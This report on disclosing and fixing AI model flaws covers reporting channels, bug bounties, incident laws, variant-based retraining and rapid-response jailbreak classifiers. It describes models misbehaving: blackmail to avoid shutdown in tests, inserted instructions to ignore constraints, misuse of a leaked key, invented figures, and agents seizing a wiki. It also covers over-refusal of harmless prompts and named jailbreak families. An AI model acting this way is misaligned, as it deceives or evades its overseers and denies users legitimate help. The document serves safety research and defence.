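The researcher in the example should also try the question on other companies' models. Appel told Stanford HAI that flaws often carry over between systems with similar training data or designs. Products built on the same base model may share its faults more directly. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, can also carry over between models.

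Longpre and Appel therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw and set a publication date. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how this could work with tags. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Publication is harder to time when a flaw affects several companies' models than when it affects one product. If one company has fixed a jailbreak and four others haven't, attackers can learn from an advisory which four to try.

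FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is a tool for sending such reports. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool diverts reports of such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30, then chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive a copy. By default the tool stores nothing, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

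Longpre and colleagues tested early versions by having security researchers report flaws they had already found. This helped them remove confusing terms, but they have not yet measured whether developers fix flaws sooner. Easier reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and faults that AI tools had made up. Speakers asked for short reports with a demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. For a model, a prompt that an engineer can run and a count of failures would serve much the same purpose.

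### Where a report can go in late 2026

OpenAI would not give the bleach report a CVE number. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements and other model behaviour, and it doesn't generally give numbers to faults on its own servers either. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, takes a similar position. It argues that the CVE list is for separate, fixable weaknesses, whereas machine learning systems in general are open to hostile inputs. In its view, a number should go to the application that exposes a model without proper controls, as in the GitLab case.

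This is a good argument against a CVE entry reading "chatbots can be jailbroken". It is weaker against an entry for a fault that occurs at a measured rate in a known version and is gone in the next, because customers of the older version would want to know. But the CVE programme's definition also supports NVIDIA's position, because the model can recommend bleach and descaler without anyone attacking it. The definition does allow for some attacks on AI. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 and gave adversarial AI its own category.

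Bug bounties have grown, though mainly for a few severe dangers. In July 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, while Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also announced that it had made its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

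Researchers still have trouble reporting flaws to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, both companies require researchers to be accepted first and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". Secrecy makes sense before a flaw is fixed, when publication could help somebody build a weapon. It is harder to justify afterwards, and it may stop the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

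After the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that produced help with hacking, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting such jailbreaks, which anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks of that model.

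The vulnerability programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. One case can't show how the company treats reports in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

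They also have an interest in better channels, because Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. Their complaint about scope is still fair, and it applies even more to faults like the bleach answer. That answer involved no jailbreak or malicious user, so a report of it would probably go through the same thumbs-down button as a complaint about tone.

### OpenAI's six incidents

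Developers also find faults themselves, and outsiders learn of them only if the company publishes. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, along with a procedure for disclosing more. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. One model added unauthorised instructions to summaries of its own earlier work, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model was looking for companies' earnings figures when it found a leaked access key in public code and used it. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them.

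Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report targets of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. The targets are for public disclosure and set no date for a repair. They also might not have led to quick disclosure of older cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before the announcement.

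The procedure is voluntary. It followed criticism of OpenAI over another incident, in which its AI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required the company to disclose the incident. The European Commission received a report but wouldn't say when.

### Legal duties to report and to fix

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but fewer require them to fix anything. The table shows the legal requirements as of early December 2026.

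| Law | Dates | Who it covers | Duty to report | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None for an individual flaw; the largest developers must follow their own published safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None for an individual flaw |
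| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay | Providers must mitigate systemic risks; the Commission can request measures or a recall |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected devices and software sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 | From December 2027, vulnerabilities without delay, for a support period of normally at least five years |
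| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including those of software and AI | None | No direct duty, but possible liability for harm from a missing safety update |

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that endangers more than 50 people or threatens more than a billion dollars in damage. If a customer of the hardware shop breathed in chlorine and went to hospital, the developer would not have to report it to California.

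The developer might have to tell the EU authorities, because the AI Act counts serious harm to one person's health as a serious incident. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers 15 days to report such harm and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Because these reports go to the authorities, other developers and the public may never see them. The article also notes that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. If the researcher found the bleach answer before anyone was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

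The AI Act has a stricter rule for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants but not usually ordinary chatbots. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, its provider must correct it, or else withdraw, disable or recall it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a patch in the software sense, but it concerns weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. A prompt injection flaw in an AI program installed on a laptop could well qualify, but the bleach answer almost certainly would not. The Act also generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website.

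The Product Liability Directive could apply to the bleach answer, since it lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including medically recognised psychological harm. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update within its control. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, and it makes an exception where the owner fails to install one. A company that publishes a corrected checkpoint therefore has a defence against a claim over an old copy that someone else kept using, whereas on its own service the company decides which version people get.

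## Writing many variants of a failure and retraining against them

A developer who accepts the bleach report has one prompt and a failure rate of 3%. The obvious repair, fine-tuning the model on that prompt paired with a safe answer, may work for only one wording, as in Mitchell's example of the prime minister. A single example does little to teach the model the broader lesson about bleach and acid.

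Developers therefore train on variants as well. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use two Tesla incidents to show the danger of fixing only the original failure. In 2023, a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in a fatal crash. In 2025, a Tesla failed to respond properly to a parked school bus and knocked down child-sized dummies. Chang and colleagues think the company fixed the case of fire trucks but not the wider failure to expect pedestrians around a stopped public service vehicle. This is partly a guess, since they infer the fire truck fix from the lack of further reported crashes of that kind.

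Their calculation is more useful. Suppose a system has M faults, which turn up one at a time and at random, and each attempt to fix one succeeds with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to fix them all is

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

A developer who fixes faults as they turn up needs many rounds, because the last few take so long to appear. If the faults fall into equal groups and one fix can clear a whole group, the number of rounds depends on the number of groups instead of the number of faults. With 1,000 faults and a 90% chance of fixing each one when it appears, the developer needs about 8,300 rounds. With 50 groups of 20 and only a 30% chance of fixing a group, about 750 are enough. These figures assume that every fault is equally likely to appear and that no fix breaks anything. The advantage disappears if the faults have little in common, and a developer with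 only one report doesn't yet know whether they do.

### From templates to retraining

The variant method grew out of software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language models by their behaviour. Most of the models they tested were classifiers, which choose a label rather than write an answer. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a customer's comment as positive, negative or neutral.

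A CheckList user starts with a list of abilities, such as handling negation or names, and tests each in up to three ways. The simplest is to give the model easy sentences whose correct label is known. The user can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and check that the label stays the same. The third way is to add something with a predictable effect. For example, the model fails if it rates a complaint to an airline as more positive after the user adds "You are lame" to the end.

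Templates can turn a few words into many tests. Two ways of saying no ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three nouns ("food", "flight", "service") make 12 sentences, and ten of each would make 1,000. In tests of this kind, Google's commercial sentiment classifier mislabelled 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the classifiers sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon all failed at least 90% of the time. Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had scored above 91% on the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark.

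Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults worth fixing. Those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5. Those also given templates produced 198 sentences per test instead of 5, but found only 6.2 faults. Most of the gain came from thinking of different things to test rather than from adding sentences of the same shape.

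CheckList finds faults but doesn't repair them. Two years later, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presented AdaTest, which does both and uses a language model to write the tests. The user starts with a handful of tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes between 25 and 150 more. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the model under test and shows the user the ones most likely to be failures. The user throws out invalid tests, sorts the rest into topics and asks for more, so each round starts closer to the fault.

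In one session, the user began with "This is not good", and the classifier correctly gave it no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the user had "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier wrongly gave a 94% chance of being positive. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, who had no technical background, found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool in which they wrote every test themselves.

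To repair the model, the user fine-tunes it on the failed tests, mixed with an equal amount of its original training data so that it doesn't lose what it had already learned. The user then tests it again, because early fixes often overcorrect. One sentiment model had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After the first round of training, it labelled almost any statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The second round of tests found this error, and the second round of training corrected it.

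Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the effect on two models, one for sentiment and one for matching questions. They counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. At the start, the question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. For six failing topics in each model, they compared a repair using 50 CheckList examples per topic with one using AdaTest. They ran AdaTest until failures became hard to find, which took about three or four rounds and produced 42 to 56 tests per topic.

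The AdaTest repairs nearly always fixed the topics they aimed at, and some others, without breaking any. The CheckList repairs often broke topics that had worked before. Repairs that used only AdaTest's first round often did too, which suggests that checking for damage after a repair mattered more than having a language model write the tests.

Ordinary testing would have missed much of this damage. On the standard test set for matching questions, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0% after the CheckList repair and to 91.1% after the AdaTest repair, so the two repairs looked equally good. On PAWS, a harder set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, accuracy was 44.4% before any repair. The CheckList repair reduced it to 32.9%, while the AdaTest repair raised it to 53.8%.

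A team at a large software company had a similar experience with a model that picks out tasks from emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and written extra training data with GPT-3. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest. Training it to recognise "the experiment will be run next week" as a task made it wrongly count "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too, and the next round fixed this error. On two new datasets, the model's score for avoiding both missed tasks and false alarms rose from 66 after the team's earlier work to about 77.

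Three hours is fast even for a software fix, but these were small models that assign labels, and labels are much easier to check than a chatbot's answers.

### One bad answer and 200 variants

The bleach report shows how a developer could apply the method to a chatbot. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer asks a language model to write 200 variants of the reported question, 50 of each of four kinds. Some reword the question, some put it inside a long message about moving house, some are in other languages, and some move the danger to a different situation, such as cleaning a stained toilet or a patio. Somebody who knows the chemistry then checks that each variant could prompt the dangerous advice.

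The developer also needs near misses, which are prompts that look similar but deserve a normal answer. Examples are "How do I descale a kettle?" and "Can I clean a drain with vinegar and bicarbonate of soda?" The developer writes 60 of these and keeps half out of training.

The developer trains the model on 40 of the rewordings and 40 of the long messages, and holds out the remaining ten of each, along with all the prompts in other languages and all the other situations. Holding out whole categories matters because the variants within a category resemble each other. A model trained on 40 rewordings will probably handle the other ten correctly, even if it has learned very little about chemistry.

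The developer tries two patches, both starting from the released checkpoint. Patch A trains on the 80 variants, each paired with a refusal to help combine the products. Patch B uses the same 80 questions, but its answers explain that acid makes bleach release chlorine and describe how to do the two jobs separately. Patch B also includes 30 near misses with ordinary answers. The developer runs each test prompt 20 times.

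| Prompts | Number | Use | Before | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 40 | Training | 3% dangerous | 0% | 0% |
| Rewordings | 10 | Held out | 3% dangerous | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Long messages | 40 | Training | 5% dangerous | 0% | 0% |
| Long messages | 10 | Held out | 5% dangerous | 1% | 0.5% |
| Other languages | 50 | Held out | 6% dangerous | 5% | 1% |
| Other situations | 50 | Held out | 4% dangerous | 4% | 1% |
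| Near misses | 30 | Held out | 1% refused | 14% | 2% |

Patch A looks excellent on its training prompts and on held-out prompts of the same two kinds, rewordings and long messages. If the developer had written only those kinds, the results would have supported a release. The other rows show that the model learned to refuse when an English speaker mentions mould and limescale in a shower. It still gives the dangerous advice in Polish and about toilets, and it now refuses one in seven harmless cleaning questions.

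Patch B has better results than Patch A, although the two are almost the same on the trained rows. The fault is now rarer, but it still appears in 1% of cases in other languages and situations.

If the developer now adds Polish and toilet questions to the training data to remove the last failures, those prompts can no longer show how widely the fix generalizes, and the next test needs a new language and new situations. Even if the developer never trains on the held-out prompts, choosing among many patches by their scores on those prompts gradually inflates the scores. AdaTest's users avoided this problem by generating new tests each time, which takes little effort when a language model writes them.

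### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes an early use of repeated testing and retraining on chatbots. Phi-3 was a family of language models, the smallest of which could run on a phone. The developers went through the cycle several times before release, in five stages:

1. They assembled safety training data from public collections, rewriting some of it, and from problems found in earlier rounds.
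2. They trained the model on this data mixed with ordinary post-training data.
3. They ran safety and quality tests on the resulting checkpoints and chose which to send on.
4. A separate group, the AI Red Team, attacked those checkpoints.
5. They identified the remaining weaknesses and used them to plan the next round of data.

Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Microsoft's red-teamers asked for harmful content directly, used public jailbreaks and wrote requests in simple codes. GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages in some longer conversations, and people wrote them in others. When the team reported a specific risk, the developers wrote training data for it in whichever of two forms worked. Some examples showed the model a good answer to imitate. Others paired a better answer with a worse one, and training made the better answer more probable relative to the worse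 one.

After several rounds, the models gave harmful responses to the red team's prompts about 75% less often than models with no safety training, averaged across kinds of harm. The red team wrote these prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the figure doesn't mean that ordinary users saw 75% less harmful content. Some of the improvement would have come from a single round, and the figure doesn't show how much the later rounds added. The red team's findings also supplied training data, so its prompts are a poor test of how well the repairs worked on other prompts.

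Results on other tests were less impressive. On an internal measure of jailbreaks, 12.3% of the smallest Phi-3 model's responses counted as harmful, compared with 15.0% for the older Phi-2. The later Phi-3.5 resisted common jailbreaks in the four languages tested. But in all four, the red team could still get it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech by role-playing with it over several messages.

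The developers ran general quality tests on every checkpoint to look for regressions. They also used XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which look unsafe. The results for four models show the cost of the safety training:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
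| Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft describes this as a familiar trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. That is broadly true of the models it tested, but Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many harmless ones. So at least some of Phi-3's refusals of harmless prompts were avoidable.

### Training on near misses

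*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal by noting that harmful training prompts contain plenty of harmless language. When a model learns to refuse the whole prompt, it also learns to associate some of those harmless words and phrases with refusal. These become "refusal triggers", and the model may also refuse an innocent request that contains one.

Developers often try to prevent this by adding harmless examples to the training data, but general examples may not help. A thousand requests for poems and recipes contain few questions about bleach, so they do little to teach the model that most questions about bleach are fine. The researchers instead wrote harmless prompts around the triggers they found in the harmful ones. In one test on Llama 2, training with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Training with the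 trigger-based prompts kept these refusals much lower with fewer examples, and still made the model safer.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) goes a step further by writing near misses in pairs. Both prompts name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation, which the model should give, and the other asks it to advocate or persuade, which the researchers want it to refuse. Since the subject is the same, the model has to tell the prompts apart by what the user is asking for. Adding these pairs greatly reduced wrongful refusals on unfamiliar prompts near the boundary, while refusals of the targeted requests stayed high. Verifying the pairs in an extra step brought no significant further improvement.

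For the bleach fault, one pair of questions might be whether to use the two products together, and whether to use one now and the other next week after rinsing. A model that has only learned to treat any mention of "bleach" as dangerous will answer the second question wrongly.

### Choosing variants that add something

A language model shown one failure and asked for more like it tends to write near-copies. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, found that the model kept the same names, structure and reasoning and changed only the wording. Their system, Forge, first describes the fault in general terms, then writes variants from that description.

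For example, an AI agent working in a set of simulated apps had to follow every classical musician with at least 16 followers. It missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge recorded both as failures to read past the first page, a description that applies to any app with more than one page of results.

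Forge writes four kinds of example from each description: some repeat the fault in a new setting, some are near misses where the correction would be wrong, some change the one detail that decides the answer, and some add distracting material. A second AI agent checks each example before training. In four of the experiments, between 73% and 98% of the examples passed.

Most of the experiments improved a model's written instructions without changing its weights. When Forge rewrote the instructions using the original examples, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 64.2. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen old ones, without targeting a fault, reduced the score to 62.4. Adding all four kinds of examples based on described faults instead raised it to 72.2.

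Yuan and Qian also used the examples to retrain a model's weights by reinforcement learning. With the same number of training steps, accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on questions that require several searches, from 69% to 73% on labelling financial data, and from 43% to 51% on legal questions. These tests measure ability, not harmful output or over-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that variety helps with safety too. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the model's unsafe answers rather than the prompts, and used them as examples of what not to do. Before this training, 75% of attacks succeeded. Training with two less varied sets of answers reduced this to 36% and 41%, and training with the most varied set reduced it to 24%.

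However, training on more varied examples doesn't always help with new kinds of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard classifiers on kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. More diverse training consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users, but for some other kinds of misbehaviour it made no difference or made detection worse. Classifiers do a different job from chatbots, but the result is a reason to test each new kind of failure separately.

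Another way to limit side effects is to retrain only part of the model. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of maths problems. The problems in each set needed the same reasoning but had different names and numbers. They kept some problems for testing and reworded others. Their method searches for the small part of the network most closely associated with the errors, about 1.4% of the units it examines, and fine-tunes only that part.

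Accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems rose from 80% to 91%, three points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. On eight unrelated benchmarks, the repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their earlier performance, though an average can hide a loss on one of them. On a set made up mostly of problems the model had got wrong, accuracy rose from 6% to 75.5%. That somewhat overstates the improvement, because a model whose answers vary between runs would get some of those problems right on a second attempt even without retraining.

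### Variants that are too close to the test

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured each method by how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a reason to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

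Researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and trained the model on about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then rewrote the answers so that the model both behaved properly and explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on such close variants almost eliminated the fault by the measure it targeted, but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much better in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often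 than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, so the examples don't put the model itself in a tempting situation. Three million tokens of this material matched the results of 85 million tokens of close variants, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

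This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the variant method, in which a developer generates thousands of prompts like the reported one and trains until the failures stop. It applies less to using variants for a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on examples of a specific jailbreak, but they regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider gap. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little in which the model used tools to act by itself.

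The bleach answer could be either kind of fault. If the model doesn't reliably know that the two products react, training on 200 variants about cleaning may well be enough. But if it left out the warning because the system prompt asked for short answers, it may also leave out a warning when a customer asks about running a petrol generator indoors. After retraining, the model could then pass every cleaning question, including the held-out ones, and still omit warnings about other dangers. To find out which fault it is, the developer would have to test short answers about other dangers before deciding what to train on.

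## Rapid response: blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

Kutasov and colleagues thought it sensible to train directly on examples of a specific jailbreak. A developer can do this by retraining the guard classifier, without changing the chatbot's weights. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one example of each kind of attack.

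Peng and colleagues started from the premise that no fixed defence against jailbreaks holds. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release. In image recognition, a decade of work and thousands of papers on protecting systems from manipulated pictures had produced what the researcher Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress". Peng's team therefore proposed that developers watch for new attacks and block each kind soon after it appears, much as a software company patches a flaw once somebody has found it.

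### A test with six kinds of attack

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six published kinds of jailbreak: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each, updates the defence and then faces new attacks. The benchmark measures three things:

- how often new attacks of the same six kinds succeed;
- how often altered versions succeed, which imitate an attacker adjusting a known trick to get past the new defence;
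- how often the system refuses harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers took the harmful requests from a standard list, using 100 for the examples, 100 to test the same kinds of attack and 100 to test the altered versions. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence could not do well just by memorising the requests.

The models under attack were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta, checked the user's message before it reached each model. Checking only the incoming message adds little delay, and the chatbot can show its answer while still writing it. But it can only stop attacks that a classifier can recognise from the prompt. In the hardware shop example, the question about mould and limescale is harmless but the answer is dangerous,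 so a guard that reads only prompts could prevent that answer only by blocking an ordinary cleaning question.

The researchers instructed another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write 1,000 variants for each kind of attack, keeping the example's approach but applying it to other harmful requests. Some of the variants were not harmful requests. For example, the model wrote a question about making a device to warn the community of an emergency when it should have written one about making a bomb.

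### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of turning the examples and variants into a defence.

| Method | What it does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any message that fits one | Very well on the kinds of attack it had seen, much worse on altered versions |
| Similarity of meaning | Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model uses them to separate attacks from harmless messages | Also much worse on altered versions |
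| Examples for the guard | The guard sees the five known attacks most similar to the new message before it decides | Lost less of its effect on altered versions |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a reminder of the chatbot's principles, which the system attaches to the user's message | Sometimes better on altered versions than on the original kinds |
| Fine-tuned guard | The researchers retrain the guard itself on attacks and harmless messages | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |

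The researchers trained the fine-tuned guard, Llama Guard 2, on about 6,000 attacks and as many harmless messages. For GPT-4o's guard they used about 5,000 attacks, leaving out many-shot jailbreaking because it never worked on that model.

With one observed example of each kind, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the kinds it had seen and 93.6% on the altered versions. If an attack used to succeed half the time, the first cut would leave 1 success in 500 attempts and the second would leave 16.

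Text patterns also reduced the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, so the fine-tuned guard was most useful against altered ones. This is probably because a text pattern matches particular strings of characters, which an attacker can change while keeping the rest of the attack. Llama Guard 2, a language model, could already recognise many harmful requests, and the retraining built on that.

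### Keeping refusals steady

Any guard can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. The guard estimates how likely each message is to be harmful, and the system blocks the message if the estimate is above a threshold. After retraining the guard, Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the system refused the same share of requests as before. Any fall in successful attacks would then have to come from the guard getting better at telling attacks from harmless messages.

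Peng and colleagues made this adjustment on the training data, and refusals still rose a little on the test conversations. The true increase may be larger, because the harmless messages in the training data also came from WildChat. They acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to that collection. They also used a version of WildChat that left out conversations automatic filters had marked as inappropriate. It therefore probably contained few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. A stricter guard is most likely to block harmless requests of this kind.

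### What the variants added

The researchers also measured how much the variants contributed to the improvement. They gave the defender one example of each kind of attack and changed only the number of variants. When there were fewer than 1,000 per kind, they repeated data to keep the training set the same size. Averaged over familiar and altered attacks, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks with no variants and about 1.3% with the maximum. Since the training sets were the same size, the difference came from the variety of the examples, not their number.

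The other methods gained less from additional variants. With more variants, attacks succeeded roughly half as often against the methods based on text patterns and similarity of meaning. The added reminder worked better than the fine-tuned guard when there were no variants, but it barely improved with more of them and ended up performing worse than the guard.

Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though not as much. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion weights) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining failures by about 40%. The improvement was uneven across the models in between, and the other four defences hardly benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest that the variety of the results and how readily a model agrees to write jailbreaks may also matter. A developer in a hurry would probably gain more from generating extra variants than from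 looking for a better model to write them.

### Detection, judging and repeated attempts

RapidResponseBench assumes that the developer can detect a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run while the user waits. The developer therefore starts with attacks known to have worked. In practice, someone has to find those attacks among millions of ordinary conversations, and an attacker with a new method has good reason to keep it secret.

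The researchers also used a language model, a version of Llama 3, to judge whether each answer was harmful. This makes it practical to test many attacks, but the judge's mistakes matter more as successful attacks become rarer. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, a judge that is wrong about one answer in a hundred could double the measured rate or reduce it to zero.

The attackers in the benchmark did not adapt to the new defence either, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance. A real attacker would test attacks on the retrained guard and keep whatever worked. Peng and colleagues accept that people who know how the defence works may find attacks that exploit it.

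The method's usefulness depends most on how much harm a single success can do. A success rate of 1.3% is low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance, 53 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer might notice someone making that many. But if one answer is enough to cause serious harm, blocking the attack the next day would be too late to prevent it.

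Rapid response is better suited to cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs the model's help for a long time. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous, because this gives the developer a chance to block it in time.

### Anthropic's use of the method

Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which adopted rapid response six months later. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

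Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes guard classifiers that check both the user's messages and the model's answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to write variants of it and retrains the classifiers on them. It aims to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat.

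The company learns about attacks in several ways. Monitoring software that is too slow for live use reviews conversations afterwards, people report universal jailbreaks through the company's bug bounty, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. These sources make the assumption about detection more reasonable, although a jailbreak that somebody uses privately and the monitors miss would still go unpatched. Retraining on outsiders' attacks also carries a risk, because people who submit attacks can poison the training data, as Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison*.

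Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test than the original benchmark. The company took about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written to attack an earlier system and split them by date. It generated variants of the older half, retrained the classifier on them and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

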